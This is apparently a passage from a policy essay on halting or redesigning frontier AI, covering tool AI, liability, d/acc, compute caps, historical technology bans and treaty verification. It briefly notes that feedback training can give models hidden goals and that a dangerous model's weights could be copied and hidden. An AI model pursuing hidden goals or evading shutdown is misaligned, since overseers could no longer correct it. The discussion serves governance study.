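Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes an alternative that relies less on new science. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions has little autonomy, and a personal assistant could be general and autonomous as long as it was not very intelligent.

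Aguirre thinks such tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he says better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial physicist, because human physicists can do it with better tools. He admits that curing every disease would take longer this way. Tools can also be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, so he wants guarantees for any that act on their own. Each guarantee would state the probability of failure and justify that figure. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always shut a system down.

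However, a programmer can build an agent from a model that only answers questions, by asking it what to do next, having other software carry out the answer, reporting the result to the model and asking again. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. Customers can therefore undo a developer's decision to build a tool rather than an agent, unless a rule or technical barrier stops them.

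### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom suggested a broader strategy, differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk and slowing those that increase it. The strategy makes sense even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of vaccines. They didn't have to be invented after long sea voyages began, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

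*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as its model. Countries that develop low-emission energy sooner can reduce the damage from climate change without giving up electricity. A similar approach for AI might be to fund guardrails and monitoring so that they are ready before companies train much more capable agents.

The strategy can include a halt. Sandbrink and colleagues say it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" technologies that increase risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cautions that the coordination this requires may be difficult. Speeding up a safe technology takes much less coordination than slowing a dangerous one.

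Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates an approach that needs less agreement, which he calls "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. Wiblin and Harris (2024) report in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* that he opposed slowing or pausing AI and wanted faster progress on technologies that protect people, such as better ways of making vaccines. 80,000 Hours promoted a programme for people who wanted to start companies developing such technologies. The programme paid their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

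Better vaccines would help against an engineered virus no matter who released it, and they don't require a treaty. But they would help much less against a superintelligence that could look for weaknesses nobody had thought to defend. Bitcoinist reported in January 2025 that Buterin thought superintelligence might be only five years away and had written that "we can't just accelerate the good". By then he wanted liability rules and other regulation as well as better defences.

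Buterin (2025), *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time, in case liability rules proved too weak. He called this a "soft pause".

### Why a safer design may need a prohibition

Safer designs have to compete with more dangerous ones. LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about the accuracy of predictions. A customer who wants software to write a program, test it and fix the errors will probably prefer an agent. After Asilomar, the rules required disabled bacteria for some experiments, so scientists put up with them even though they were maddening to grow.

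Aguirre's case for AI tools assumes that governments have closed the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He says many companies now building AI tools implicitly assume the same, presumably because a system that could do everything their products do would put them out of business.

In another chapter, *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total compute behind anything a model produces, a thousand times the training cap in the MIRI draft. Models also couldn't run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. He concedes that limits this high probably wouldn't prevent AGI, so he adds strict liability for systems that combine all three dangerous properties. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Developers whose systems lacked one of the properties could qualify for the usual,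 milder rules.

Liability alone might not be enough. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 billion more than a tool but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that cared only about money would choose the tool only if it expected a catastrophe to cost it more than $1 trillion in damages. Few companies could pay that, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale dangers. He also wants a licensing system, criminal liability for individuals in some cases, and an international agreement against superintelligence.

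Carlsmith argues that a temporary halt needs good designs too, because the world will want safe systems when the halt ends. People may also accept a prohibition more readily if they can use good tools in the meantime.

### Stop now and choose a destination later

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks people can agree to stop before they agree on any of this. He compares the situation to a house fire. You put out the fire first, then decide whether to go on living there, and later work out why it started and whether to use the stove again. People with very different hopes for AI could join a campaign to stop it, but a detailed plan for the future might divide them. Krueger wants everyone to have a say in that plan, and thinks the public will need time to learn enough about AI.

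His ideas for how to use a pause are more social than technical. He wants societies to get better at making decisions together, so that competition no longer sets the pace of AI. He also suggests new rights, such as the right to appeal important decisions to a human and the right to refuse to let companies use your data. But he doesn't think anyone has to settle these questions before stopping.

One reader replied that "Stop AI" has limited appeal because it promises only that things will get worse more slowly. The reader cited the political messaging expert Anat Shenker-Osorio, who advises campaigners to offer a brighter future. The reader suggested deciding what AI should do, then stopping whatever doesn't fit, and thought that stopping without a plan would be bad policy when so many people already use AI and investors have spent so much on it.

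The climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues gives this reply little support, because none of the messages it tested made people work harder for the cause.

The fire comparison is weak too, because nobody wants a house fire to continue, while many people find AI useful. It is also easier to tell when a fire is out than when AI development has stopped. Protesters can leave open what should happen after a halt, and the mixed coalition behind the 2026 walkout probably had to, but legislators must specify what remains legal and who may lift the ban.

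### Do advocates of a halt only complain?

The accusation fits some campaigners, but many of the best-known advocates have drafted detailed alternatives. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty. Aguirre has written rules for counting and reporting compute, and proposes an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips and software for trustworthy AI. Bengio wants AI development to slow down and is trying to build a different kind of AI.

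Little of this works yet. No government has adopted the treaty, and LawZero has no product. More design work would help, but the Lucas Aerospace stewards had prototypes and still could not make their company manufacture them. Unlike the stewards, LawZero can develop its own system without an employer's permission, but it can't make Google or OpenAI use it.

### Does working inside a company speed up AI?

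People who try to improve AI from inside a leading company are accused of speeding up the development they mean to restrain. Amodei admits there is a tension, because the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but being in front also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible. Since Amodei says that a company can set an example without leading, Mowshowitz doubts that the benefits of leading justify speeding up the field.

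Safety research can also make AI easier to sell. In 2017 Amodei and others published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which helps when a goal is hard to specify in code. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Bengio and colleagues now list this method among the causes of hidden goals, because it rewards a system for its effect on the people judging it.

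In an open letter that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers to consider quitting. He granted that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who accepted the race and tried to do their own part safely. Bengio has an interest in their leaving, since he wrote that organisations like LawZero lack time and "people like you".

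Whether leaving an AI company helps depends partly on who replaces the person who leaves. If the company can easily hire someone just as careful, one resignation does it little harm and may give LawZero a good researcher. If it hires someone less careful, its models may become more dangerous and arrive just as soon. A few hundred resignations at once could slow a company down, because so few people have the necessary skills.

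The best evidence for staying is the employees' statement of July 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed. But the signatories did not threaten to leave if nothing came of it. Employees who stay could put more pressure on their companies by saying publicly what would make them resign.

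## What the cases have in common, and how AI differs

Whether critics of AI want to stop it or to change its design, they are asking organisations to give up something valuable. In the past, such requests have worked best when the sacrifice was small or when those making it had an alternative.

| What people tried to restrain | Who tried | How long it lasted | Could others check? | Cost of holding back | Substitute | How it ended |
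|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and threshing machines, England, 1802–1830 | Machine breakers | Several years in some districts | Yes, locally | Hangings, perhaps lost trade | Hand labour | Troops and harsh laws, though threshing machines never fully returned |
| All dangerous nuclear work, 1946 | United States, through the UN | Never began | Only with very intrusive inspections | American monopoly, Soviet secrecy | None | Soviet refusal |
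| Nuclear tests, 1958 | United States and Soviet Union | Nearly 3 years | Not underground | Delayed weapons | None | Soviet tests resumed |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Most nuclear powers | 63 years so far | Yes, from a distance | Small | Underground tests | Still in force |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Most countries | 58 years so far | Mostly | No bomb, and regular inspections | Allies' protection, for some | Still in force, but North Korea left |
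| Large nuclear arsenals (New START), 2010 | United States and Russia | About 15 years | Yes, until 2020 | Small | The warheads they kept | Expired |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Most countries | 54 years so far | No | Small for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons, for some | Still in force, despite Soviet cheating |
| Some recombinant DNA work, 1974 | Biologists | 7 months to 2 years | Only through publications | Delayed research | Other experiments | Safety rules replaced it |
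| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Scientists, national laws | 11 years so far | Poorly | Small so far | Usually | Still holds, with one known violator |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists | 2 years so far | Poorly | Small so far | Mirror molecules | Still holds |
| Military work at Lucas Aerospace, 1976 | Shop stewards | Never began | Yes | One leader's job | About 150 product ideas | Management refused |
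| New American reactors, 1970s | Regulators, protesters, high costs | About 35 years | Yes | Air pollution | Coal and gas | Government now supports them |
| German reactors, 2011 | Government | All closed since 2023 | Yes | Air pollution, higher costs | Other power stations | Still closed |
| Supersonic flight over the United States, 1973 | Government | 53 years so far | Yes | Slower travel | Ordinary airliners | Repeal under way |
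| Training beyond GPT-4, 2023 | Campaigners | Never began | No | None | Existing models | Companies carried on |
| Some AI training, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks | Barely | Small | Existing models | Companies decide for themselves |

### Starting, keeping, checking and ending a halt

Most of these halts started because few people had to agree to them. President Nixon could give up germ weapons on his own authority, one agency could ban supersonic flight over land, and a single committee of biologists could call for the pause of 1974. Baruch's plan, the Lucas Plan and the 2023 call for an AI pause each needed the consent of someone who expected to do better by refusing.

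Whether a halt lasted depended largely on how much anyone could gain by breaking it. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and secretly developed germ weapons because it saw a military advantage in doing so. Nobody in Germany could gain much by secretly running a reactor.

Outsiders could easily check for reactors, supersonic flights and open-air nuclear explosions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI, because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. Yet the biologists of 1974 kept their promise without inspectors, since secret cheating would have earned them no credit. Checking matters most when people can profit from cheating in secret, as an AI company could by using a forbidden model internally to speed up its research.

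Few of these halts had a good plan for ending. The recombinant DNA pause is the best example of one that did, because safety rules were ready to replace it. New START expired with no successor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none gave criteria for deciding that the treaty had done its job. Their terms for ending mostly cover how a single country can leave.

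Finke suggests that an AI agreement should last five years, while a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member that wanted the agreement to end could therefore refuse to agree until it expired. The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness, because it requires consensus to lift its restrictions and any member could therefore keep them in place.

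### Surveys of technologies that people gave up

Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog covers a much wider range of history, listing more than twenty documented examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned and sorting them by cause. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and given up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

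Some technologies were delayed for reasons other than fear. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other examples hardly count as restraint. The flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years, because nobody had thought of it sooner.

Maas thinks the number of cases is probably higher, because some abandoned projects left no public record. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if the government that dropped it was worried about the risks or wanted to keep a treaty. This is a fair warning, but some abandoned weapons really were impractical, and counting them as examples of restraint makes governments look more cautious than they were.

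Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked whether protest had helped to restrain geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, spent only two to five hours on each case and then estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome.

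The highest estimates are for Britain's tougher climate policies in 2019 (40 to 70 percentage points), the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment (30 to 60) and Europe's near-halt on GM crops (30 to 50). The estimates are much lower for the nuclear arms treaties that followed the protests of the 1980s (5 to 15) and for stricter international rules on CFCs (1 to 10). These are rough guesses, but they suggest that protesters have more influence over their own governments than over treaties, and a worldwide halt to AI would need a treaty.

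The GM case is encouraging for campaigners who don't want to wait for a disaster. European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, although they had caused no catastrophe. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were among the events that alarmed people, though neither involved GM crops. Biotechnology companies lobbied hard and still lost. But European shoppers could easily buy other food.

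The ozone agreement, which Miotti cites as a precedent for banning superintelligence, was also easier to reach than it may look. Harrison writes that even acting alone, the United States could have gained about $3.5 trillion by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The chemical company DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes. Andrew Lensen, a New Zealand AI lecturer quoted in Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), also says that the ozone case had a clear alternative and a low cost. Lensen would love to see a global agreement to slow AI but finds it hard to imagine in current world politics.

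### Is AI like electricity?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that nobody has ever held back a general-purpose technology for long. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the printing press, spread through the whole economy and lead to many other inventions. The Ottoman Empire, for example, did without a printing press until 1727 but then adopted one.

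Harrison replies that even a short delay to AI might be vital, whatever happens in the long run, and that these technologies are a poor comparison. How easily people can restrain a technology depends on who is developing it and why. Individual tinkerers developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, while a few very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore prefers to compare AI with technologies driven by similar commercial and political forces, such as nuclear power.

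This is a good reason to doubt that AI must spread as electricity did, but it doesn't make a halt easy. A government can regulate a few companies more easily than thousands of tinkerers, but those companies can also afford to lobby against regulation. Wide use also makes a technology harder to stop, because every user would lose something if it were halted. In 2023 Harrison could describe AI as having fairly narrow uses, but by 2026 OpenAI alone had about a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

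### Kevin Kelly's forty bans

In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reaches the much gloomier conclusion that "prohibitions are in effect postponements". He argues that a technology banned in one place thrives somewhere else and later returns. Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years, counting only official bans by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture, and found about forty. A few lasted for centuries, including a ban on ocean-going ships in Ming China and one on silk reeling in Italy, but later bans were shorter.

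Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that have ended, so it leaves out long-running ones still in force, such as the American ban on supersonic flight over land. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* gives other current examples, including strict bans on genetically modified organisms in Russia and Peru, and bans or restrictions on the pesticide DDT in more than 38 countries.

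Leaving out current bans also makes recent ones look shorter than they are. Suppose bans in every period last 100 years on average and are equally likely to end in any year. Among bans that began *x* years ago and have already ended, the average length in years is

100 − *x*/(e^(*x*/100) − 1).

For bans that began 500 years ago, this is about 97 years. For bans that began 50 years ago, it is about 23, because any that last more than 50 years have not ended yet. Kelly's chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become less durable. They may have become less durable, but his chart can't show whether they did.

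His definition also excludes most of the cases in the table. Biologists paused their work in 1974 without an official ban, and American reactor construction stalled under ordinary regulation.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Optimists choose cases by outcome too. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, and Maas looked for technologies that people had given up. Suppose societies had seriously tried to stop 100 dangerous but profitable technologies and succeeded with ten. An optimist could accurately list the ten successes and a pessimist the ninety failures, but someone who read only one of the lists couldn't tell that the success rate was 10 per cent.

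Lists like these can still refute sweeping claims. Germany's closed reactors disprove the claim that nobody ever gives up a profitable technology, and the Soviet germ programme disproves the claim that a treaty is enough. But none of these surveys chose its cases in a way that lets us estimate the odds of success. To do that, a researcher would need to choose technologies by what people knew beforehand, such as every invention that experts in 1960 thought both valuable and dangerous, and then see what happened to each.

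The facts are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, while Maas gives 250 years for what seems to be the same policy. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts lists only three cases it has investigated and a larger number of plausible ones it has not. Hatz notes that researchers who draw lessons from nuclear weapons have only one history to study and can't rerun it with a different policy.

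### For ever, for decades or for a few years

No past case can show that people could stop AI forever, because the oldest treaties in the table are about sixty years old. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* finds several worldwide pauses of about fifty years and treats them as useful evidence about a halt of a century, but not about one of a thousand years.

People have repeatedly halted technologies for several decades, though usually when they had a substitute or gave up little. Military rivals have also limited weapons they had not yet built. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships, though several members violated or evaded it before Japan withdrew in the 1930s. A 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Both countries kept their missiles, so neither had to rely on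 the treaty for its safety.

A delay of a few years requires much less than a permanent halt. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments with a published letter, and the superpowers paused nuclear testing for almost three years without a treaty. The main danger is that someone uses the pause to prepare for the restart, as the Soviet Union did.

Limits on use have been easier to agree on than bans, because the parties can keep most of what they want. Countries kept testing nuclear bombs underground, and Hollywood's studios can still use AI under the writers' contract. Such limits could help with many of AI's harms, but they would not satisfy people who think superintelligence would be dangerous even if its developer never released it.

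Design changes have worked when someone had the power to require them. NIH could require researchers to use disabled bacteria, but the Lucas stewards could not make their company adopt the products they proposed.

### AI's strengths and weaknesses as a target

| Feature of AI | Closest past case | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Few frontier developers | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Helps |
| Concentrated chip supply | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Helps while it lasts |
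| Visible data centres | Nuclear plants | Helps to find large projects |
| Public worry | German nuclear power | Helps, but mainly in democracies |
| Commercial value | Nuclear power, but with weaker substitutes | Hinders |
| Military rivalry | The nuclear arms race | Hinders |
| Software that anyone can copy | Germs, which multiply | Hinders |
| Falling costs | CRISPR | Hinders more each year |
| Speed | None | Hinders |

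The AI industry is unusually concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a government could restrain them through their suppliers as well as directly.

But total compute is growing so fast that inspectors could find 99 per cent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a forbidden training run. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips. One per cent of that, running at half its top speed, could reach the MIRI draft's training cap in about 16 hours.

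Public worry improves the chances of a halt less than American polls suggest, because China would also have to take part. Finke notes that survey data are sparse in most countries outside the United States and Britain.

Commercial value is the most obvious obstacle to stopping AI. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure and equipment at nearly $1 trillion a year. But who gets the value may matter more than how much there is. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition has prevented even small experiments. The benefits would be spread over the whole world, so no company stood to earn much of that money. AI Impacts calls this its biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong incentives. AI companies expect to keep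 a good part of the value they create, so they have far more reason to fight a ban.

Existing models could partly substitute for more powerful ones. A halt that let people keep using existing models would take much less away from the public than shutting them down, but it would not reassure a government that thought its rival was secretly building something better.

### Which differences are decisive?

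*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Its author works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who warned that a pause might become permanent. Peter Barnett thinks governments could reverse four of the developments, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. He thinks six would be difficult to reverse and five almost impossible, including cheaper training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

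These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they challenge both sides of the debate. Governments and policies change, which weakens the pessimists' frequent appeals to President Trump's rejection of a slowdown or Beijing's distrust of Amodei. The concentrated chip supply, which optimists often cite, matters less as each chip can do more. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cap on training that would last 6.3 years at the low end of that range would last about 1.7 years at the high end.

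Experts disagree about how much surveillance a sustained halt would require. Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose fear that an indefinite ban would require a global police state. *Muddling Along* replies that in 1978 few people would have expected ordinary regulation to hold back American nuclear power for 45 years. It argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places, and that when regulation crushes innovation in one of them, the work usually doesn't move abroad. This is less reassuring about AI, because China already has strong AI companies.

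*Muddling Along* also expected algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long halt, as money and talent moved to other industries. That was reasonable in 2023, when people did nearly all the research. Peter Barnett warns that restrictions on researchers would achieve far less once AI could do the research itself, as it already does in part.

Secrecy could help keep better methods from spreading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions an American precedent, the "born secret" rule, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. But Soviet spies learned many of the Manhattan Project's secrets. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that important AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security, so rivals would stay close behind.

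The most serious difference between AI and nuclear power may be how completely a halt would have to succeed. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, so rules that stop most plants remove most of the danger. But a single AI system might endanger everyone, in which case a halt as successful as the American stall in reactor building would not be enough. People who expect AI's harms to grow gradually can accept a halt that only most developers respect.

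Peter Barnett argues that timing matters most. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Until someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, much as they now monitor the plants that make plutonium. Afterwards, they would also have to search for copies of a file of about one terabyte, which would be about as easy to hide as a vial of anthrax because it fits on a portable drive.
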